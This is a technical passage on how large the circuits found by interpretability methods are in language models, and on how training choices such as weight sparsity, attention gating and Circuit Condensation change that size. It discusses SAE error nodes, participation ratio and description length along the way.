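Instead of using the model's own neurons, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder and use its features as the components of a circuit. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as

$$x = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is its direction, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. For any one input, most of the f_i are zero.

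If we insert many autoencoders into a model and drop each one's reconstruction error ε, the errors accumulate and ruin the model's performance. Researchers therefore often add ε back as an error node. They can keep this node in the circuit or ablate it, like any feature, but it may contain any amount of uninterpreted information.

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that error nodes make bad autoencoders look better. In the invented example below, each autoencoder splits a margin of 10 logits between one error node and features worth 0.1 logits each.

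| | Good autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Margin carried by features | 9 logits, in 90 features | 2 logits, in 20 features |
| Margin carried by the error node | 1 logit | 8 logits |
| Nodes needed for F = 0.9, error node allowed | 81 | 11 |
| Nodes needed for F = 0.9, features only | 90 | Impossible |

The poor autoencoder gives the smaller circuit because one node, the one for its reconstruction error, accounts for most of the answer. If an autoencoder reproduced nothing, that node alone would make a circuit with perfect faithfulness.

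Arora and colleagues allowed error nodes into their feature circuits if the nodes scored highly enough. This may have given the feature circuits an unfair advantage over the neuron circuits, which have no error term because neurons reproduce the MLP exactly. The neuron circuits still matched the feature circuits.

The Gemma 9B project avoids error nodes by using only four autoencoders, placed about ten layers apart in the residual stream, and by learning which features to keep. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. Its IOI circuits were much larger, because a name needs a feature in each of the four autoencoders it passes through, even if the layers in between do nothing to it. So the feature count partly measures how many autoencoders the experimenter inserted. It also leaves out everything that happens between them, including how the model computes the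 features.

### Features trained to have few connections

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. Each feature usually depends slightly on many earlier features, and these weak connections can have a large combined effect.

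One researcher tried to remove the long tail by training cross-layer transcoders, along with sparse autoencoders for the attention layers, on Pythia-70M, a model with six layers. During training, a mask learns which connections between features to keep. In simplified form, the later features are

$$\tilde F_{\text{later}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\,\tilde F_{\text{earlier}}\Big)$$

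Here V contains the connection strengths, M contains a 1 for each connection kept and a 0 for each one removed, and σ is the activation function. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each strength by its own 0 or 1.

The researcher measured the share of variance in the model's activations that the trained features failed to reproduce, and plotted this error against the median number of connections per working feature. The error fell as the number of connections rose, but it stayed high. Many features never activated, and errors from early layers built up in later ones even with every connection open.

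The plot shows how well the features reproduce activations on text in general, so although it resembles an error curve, it doesn't show how well a circuit reproduces one prediction. The mask is the same for every input, and each point on the plot comes from a separate training run with its own features. Moving along the horizontal axis therefore changes the features as well as the number of connections between them.

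The number of connections depends on how finely training divides concepts into features. If elephants, lizards, cats and other animals each have a separate feature, a later feature that responds to animals in general may need hundreds of connections. With a single animal feature, it would need one. The count also omits the computation of attention patterns, which the researcher copied from the original model.

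### Measures that do not count edges

The participation ratio estimates how many edges share the attribution, without setting a cut-off. If edge e has score a_e, the ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_e |a_e|\right)^2}{\sum_e a_e^2}$$

When k edges have equal scores and the rest score zero, PR = k. Senthil Kumar calculated PR for IOI before any retraining and got 51 of 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, 331 of 8,993 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,018 of 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. The largest value is 20 times the smallest, but each is between 2% and 4% of the edges in its graph.

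A related measure is the number of edges that make up a given share of the total attribution, such as 90%. The toy models show where the two measures fail. Each component's score here is the margin lost when only that component is removed.

| Model | Participation ratio | Components with 90% of the attribution | Fewest components that recover 90% of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
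| Even spread | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Long tail | 34 | 473 | 473 |
| Copies | Undefined | Undefined | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Push and pull | 11 | 75 | 3 |

The participation ratio squares the scores, so it gives little weight to a long tail of small ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which applies the same formula to the dimensions of text embeddings, notes that an entropy-based measure is more sensitive to the tail. For the long-tail model, the entropy measure gives about 180 components and the participation ratio gives 34. Both are well below the 473 components needed to recover 90% of the margin.

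Both measures in the table come from scores for single components, so they miss interactions. Nine of the all-or-nothing components account for 90% of the attribution but recover nothing, and the copies all score zero, so neither measure is defined for them. But unlike the error curve, both measures describe the intact model. They are also unaffected by idle edges, which lower a circuit's percentage by making the graph larger. Splitting edges can still change them, and dividing every edge into three equal parts would triple the participation ratio.

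Researchers already use shares of attribution to prune attribution graphs, which trace a single prediction through learned features. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with many different thresholds and records how often each edge survives:

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}\big[e \in E^{(b)}\big]$$

An edge's stability is the fraction of pruned graphs that contain it, so an edge that survives in 15 of 20 graphs has a stability of 0.75. Stability shows which edges depend on an arbitrary threshold, but an edge with a badly estimated score can still survive in every graph. The graphs also contain error nodes, so a small graph that accounts for most of the attribution may leave much of the prediction unexplained.

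Description length measures how much information it takes to specify a circuit. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k edges from n, so identifying one choice takes

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k} \approx k\log_2\frac{n}{k} + (n-k)\log_2\frac{n}{n-k} - \frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{2\pi k(n-k)}{n}$$

bits. For 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the three terms are 5,022, 1,420 and 6, so the total is 5,022 + 1,420 − 6 = 6,436 bits, or about 6.4 bits per edge.

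Measuring a circuit by the number of bits needed to specify it accounts for the size of the graph, since each edge takes more bits to identify when there are more to choose from. It can also account for regular structure. If a circuit consists of every edge among 26 of the 144 heads, we can specify it by naming the heads, which takes about 95 bits regardless of the number of edges.

But a large circuit can have a short description. Specifying 31,491 edges takes as many bits as specifying 1,000, because we can list the 1,000 left out instead. Coarse graphs also give short descriptions. Senthil Kumar's 58-edge circuit takes about 376 bits and his 13-edge circuit about 76, mainly because the coarser graph leaves more of the computation inside its components. To describe the computation, we would have to describe those components as well. Even at one bit per weight, a single MLP in GPT-2 small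 would take over 700 times as many bits as the list of 1,000 edges.

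## How training changes circuit size while behaviour stays the same

A task may not have a fixed circuit size. In Elimadi's comparison of two versions of GPT-2, adversarial training changed how many edges IOI needed but barely changed accuracy. That change in size was a side effect, but other researchers have trained models to have smaller circuits on purpose.

### Training with most weights at zero

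In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights started at 100% and fell over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. With so few nonzero weights, a neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many entries.

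They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their nodes are very small: one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. To find a circuit, they gave each node i an adjustable number τ_i, which a step function σ turns into 1 (keep) or 0 (ablate), and minimised

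$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\tau_i)$$

where λ sets the penalty for each node kept. Ablated nodes take their average value over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which a model would get by giving the right answer a probability of 86% on every prompt.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general code. The sparse model's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

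The factor of 16 depends on how Gao and colleagues count edges. They count each nonzero weight as one edge, and a dense model has a nonzero weight between almost every pair of nodes that can be connected. If a dense circuit has 40 nodes that all feed 40 others, it has 1,600 edges. With 10 nodes on each side, it would have 100. A fourfold drop in nodes therefore gives a sixteenfold drop in edges, even if no weights are set to zero.

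Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

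The sparse and dense models also come from separate training runs, so they may solve the same task in different ways. In one case, though, the sparse circuit predicted how dense models would behave. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a sparse model averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A very long nested list should dilute that average and lead the model to close too few brackets. Both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this mistake. The dense models may use the same averaging, although other mechanisms could produce the same error.

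### Sparser attention in a finished model

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from finished models instead of training new ones. They put a gate on every attention link, meaning the connection by which one head carries information from one token to another. The gate between tokens i and j opens with a probability that depends on the head's query and key vectors for them. Further training then reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss, CE, below a limit τ:

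$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\big[|A_l|\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CE} \le \tau$$

θ is the model's weights and |A_l| is the number of open gates in layer l. The loss limit was 3.50 for GPT-2, which had an original loss of 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and an original loss of 2.25. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo used 0.44%.

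Draye and colleagues then ranked heads and links by patching them one at a time, and counted how many they had to keep to recover 90% of the logit difference. On versions of IOI, greater-than and the docstring task, the sparse models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals, but only 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads. The drop in heads was larger on a letter-copying task in GPT-2, from 61 to 9.

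The number of links falls most, as expected, because the training penalises links directly. If a head goes from 200 useful links to two, its link count falls a hundredfold, but the head is still in the circuit. The head count is closer to the circuit sizes in the other experiments, and it suggests a real but much smaller change. Draye and colleagues tried zeros and averages as replacement values and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model, so some comparisons may mix two kinds of ablation.

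### Circuit Condensation

The penalty on attention links applies to all text and singles out no task. Senthil Kumar's method, Circuit Condensation, shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour. It trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that amounts to 1% or 2% of the model's size, and leaves the original weights fixed. Starting with all edges in place, it repeats four steps:

1. **Rank.** EAP-IG scores the edges that remain.
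2. **Prune.** The lowest-scoring 30% switch to their values from the corrupted prompt.
3. **Retrain.** The adapter learns to make the pruned model's next-token probabilities match those of the original model.
4. **Accept or undo.** The cut stands if task accuracy stays within five percentage points of its starting value, both in the pruned model and with all edges restored. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, must also rise by no more than 5% on a separate set of 320 prompts. If the cut fails, the program returns to the last accepted state and tries a smaller one.

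In the third step, Senthil Kumar trained the adapter to match all the probabilities, not just to give the right answer. Training only for the right answer might have led the adapter to learn a new way to do the task through the remaining edges. Matching all the probabilities makes that less likely, though it constrains only the model's outputs.

He tested four behaviours: IOI, subject–verb agreement, docstring completion and induction. The eight models came from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had up to 4 billion parameters. He did three runs for each of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. In 30 combinations, the median condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unchanged model. On average it was 8.1 times smaller, and one induction run produced a circuit 316 times smaller.

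| | IOI | Agreement | Induction | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times smaller than EAP-IG's circuit | 17.7 | 5.1 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| Times smaller than with the same search and no retraining | 22.7 | 4.5 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy with all edges | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy without the condensed circuit | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy without as many random edges | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

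The two exceptions are docstring completion in Qwen3-0.6B, where condensation kept 1,877 edges and EAP-IG needed 798, and agreement in GPT-2, where condensation kept 453 and EAP-IG needed 240. Senthil Kumar attributes such results to the limit on perplexity, which stopped the pruning early. Accuracy on docstring completion was still perfect when pruning stopped. The exceptions therefore show only that the adapter could not concentrate these behaviours further without making the model worse at other text, not that the behaviours resist concentration.

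### Retraining or a better search

Repeated ranking alone explains very little of the reduction in circuit size. The program that finds the condensed circuits ranks the edges again after every cut, while EAP-IG ranks them once. Senthil Kumar tested the effect of this difference by running the same program without the adapter. The resulting circuits were only about 9% smaller than EAP-IG's, and they were larger than the condensed ones in 29 of 32 combinations, by 7.4 times on average.

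Training without pruning explains little of the reduction in circuit size either. Training the adapter with every edge in place left the participation ratio at 0.99 of its starting value. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task roughly halved the size of the circuits that EAP-IG found, but they were still 4.7 times larger than the condensed ones.

The frozen-weight control separates the effect of retraining from the effect of this particular search, but a better search of the unchanged models might still close some of the gap in circuit size. The frozen methods in the comparison rank edges or remove them greedily, and Wu and Barez's best-of-N search found much smaller circuits than EAP-IG without changing any weights.

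Another of Senthil Kumar's experiments is harder to explain this way, because it uses the same search throughout. After condensing a behaviour, he put all the edges back and ran an ordinary search for each of the four behaviours in both the retrained model and the original. The circuit for the targeted behaviour was typically 16 times smaller in the retrained model for IOI, 8 times for induction, 4 times for agreement and 2 times for docstring completion. Circuits for the behaviours he had not targeted typically stayed the same size. So the circuit size that a given search finds for a given task depends heavily on the model's weights.

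The condensed sizes also depend on the training method. When Senthil Kumar trained the adapter and the choice of edges together, without the cycle of cuts, the method found no valid circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations. But it needed only 5 edges for IOI in GPT-2, where condensation had kept 58, and 21 for agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, where condensation had kept 263.

### Exhaustive tests

A circuit of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many to check whether a smaller circuit inside it would be enough. Nineteen of the condensed circuits had 13 edges or fewer, so each had at most 8,192 subsets, and Senthil Kumar tested all of them on 200 prompts. In 11 of the circuits, no smaller subset kept accuracy within the tolerance. Seven others had one to three unnecessary edges, and the last had 12 edges when 3 were enough.

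These 11 circuits have been shown to be exactly minimal only among subsets of the edges that condensation kept, with the adapter in place. A smaller circuit could still exist among the edges it discarded. The evidence also comes from few models. Judging by the circuit sizes, 17 of the 19 belong to the two Gemma models, where the perplexity limit rarely stopped the pruning. Without the Gemma models, the average reduction compared with EAP-IG falls from 8.1 to 5.8 times.

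Small circuits also make it practical to measure the interaction between every pair of edges. Senthil Kumar did this for 169,476 pairs across 48 runs and found interacting edges in every circuit, even those with only three edges, so the edges of a minimal circuit do not contribute independently. In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, as in the all-or-nothing toy model.

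### Twenty-four heads instead of sixty-one

Wang and colleagues worked out GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) by hand, which provides a reference for checking other circuits on this task. At equal accuracy, the condensed circuit has 58 edges among 24 heads, compared with 256 edges among 61 heads for the circuit from the unchanged model.

| | Condensed circuit | Circuit from the unchanged model |
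|---|---|---|
| Heads | 24 | 61 |
| Heads that also appear in the manual circuit | 17 | 25 |
| Heads with no published role | 7 | 36 |
| Heads of the manual circuit that are missing | 9 | 1 |

The condensed circuit is easier to read because 71% of its heads have a known role, compared with 41% in the larger one. It keeps all three main name movers but lacks three of the eight backups and the heads that pass information from each token to the next. Senthil Kumar therefore calls it a sufficient part of the published mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

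The 36 heads without a published role could be useless and included only because of a poor ranking. They could also do work in the original GPT-2 that retraining made unnecessary. We can't tell which from the number of heads alone.

### Reinforcement learning and spread

Training can also make attribution less concentrated. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models of about 7 billion parameters before and after further training. Three learned from their own attempts at problems, using the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO, and the fourth learned from pairs of better and worse answers, using a method called DPO.

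For each model, they selected maths questions that both versions answered correctly and with answers of similar length. They scored the edges between whole attention and MLP layers with a form of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses zeros as replacement values. They measured concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme scores stand out from the rest, and entropy, which is high when the scores are varied.

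With text up to half the average solution length on MATH, a collection of competition problems, kurtosis fell from 303 to 189 in DeepSeek-Math after GRPO and from 285 to 220 in Mistral after PPO, while entropy rose in both. There were exceptions, such as Mistral's scores becoming more concentrated with only the first few tokens of each solution. After DPO, kurtosis on MATH also fell, but the other measures moved in different directions.

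These results show a wider spread of attribution but don't establish that the circuit is larger. Zhang and colleagues left every edge in place, so they did not test how many were enough to reproduce the answer. The spread of single-edge scores can differ greatly from the size of the smallest set of edges that is enough, as it did in the toy models. They also scored each version on the solutions it wrote itself, so some of the difference may come from the text rather than the weights.

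Senthil Kumar tried reinforcement learning on his short-answer tasks. GRPO reduced the participation ratio to 0.72 times its starting value, which means more concentration, while REINFORCE, an older method, raised it to 1.88 times and badly damaged the model. He considers these runs inconclusive because the models' answers earned the reward either almost never or almost always, which left little to learn from. The effect of reinforcement learning on circuit size is therefore not established.

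### Was the behaviour concentrated before training?

A small circuit in a retrained model shows that the model can produce the behaviour with few edges. It doesn't show that the original model also used few edges and that retraining only made the circuit easier to find. Suppose that 1,000 components contribute equally to the margin, that their contributions rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and that training moves their whole contribution into one of them. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, including its errors, but the number of components needed for 90% of the margin falls from 900 to one.

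Senthil Kumar replies that the condensed circuits still describe the original models. In the typical run, the circuits give the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts. On IOI in GPT-2, the condensed circuit's KL divergence from the original is 0.056, compared with 0.50 for the larger circuit from the unchanged model. This agreement is close, but the adapter was trained to minimise this divergence, and the larger circuit had no comparable training.

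The evidence on errors is more independent. Senthil Kumar tested whether a circuit's margin for the right answer was lower on prompts that the original model got wrong. His score is the chance that the margin is lower on a random prompt the model got wrong than on a random prompt it got right, so guessing scores 0.5. The median was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for circuits of the same size from the original models, and the condensed circuits scored higher in 10 of 11 cases. But at their full size, the circuits from the original models reached 0.981. All 11 cases involve agreement or induction, because the models made too few errors on IOI to test it.

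The retrained models behave like the originals only on prompts close to those used in training. Retraining typically raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 9% and lowered accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by five to seven percentage points. In three of the four model families, the retrained models also did worse on harder IOI prompts.

A stronger part of the reply is that the circuit EAP-IG found in the original model typically contained every edge of the condensed circuit. A random set of edges the size of the condensed circuit would have had 8% of its edges in the original circuit. Condensation therefore seems to build on connections that already mattered rather than create a route through unused parts of the model. However, the original model may also have relied on many of the edges that condensation removed.

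One experiment on IOI suggests that training did shrink the circuit. Senthil Kumar replaced the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers with the same signal from another prompt, then checked whether the answer changed as the published algorithm predicts. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in the larger circuit and 64.5% in the unmodified GPT-2. The original model probably has other routes that can preserve its answer when this signal changes, and the condensed circuit has lost most of them. After condensation, the 20 highest-ranked heads are enough for 94% accuracy. In the original model, the top 20 do no better than guessing, and it takes about 60 to match that accuracy. A better ranking might lower that number, but the signal-swapping result doesn't depend on finding the smallest circuit in the original model.
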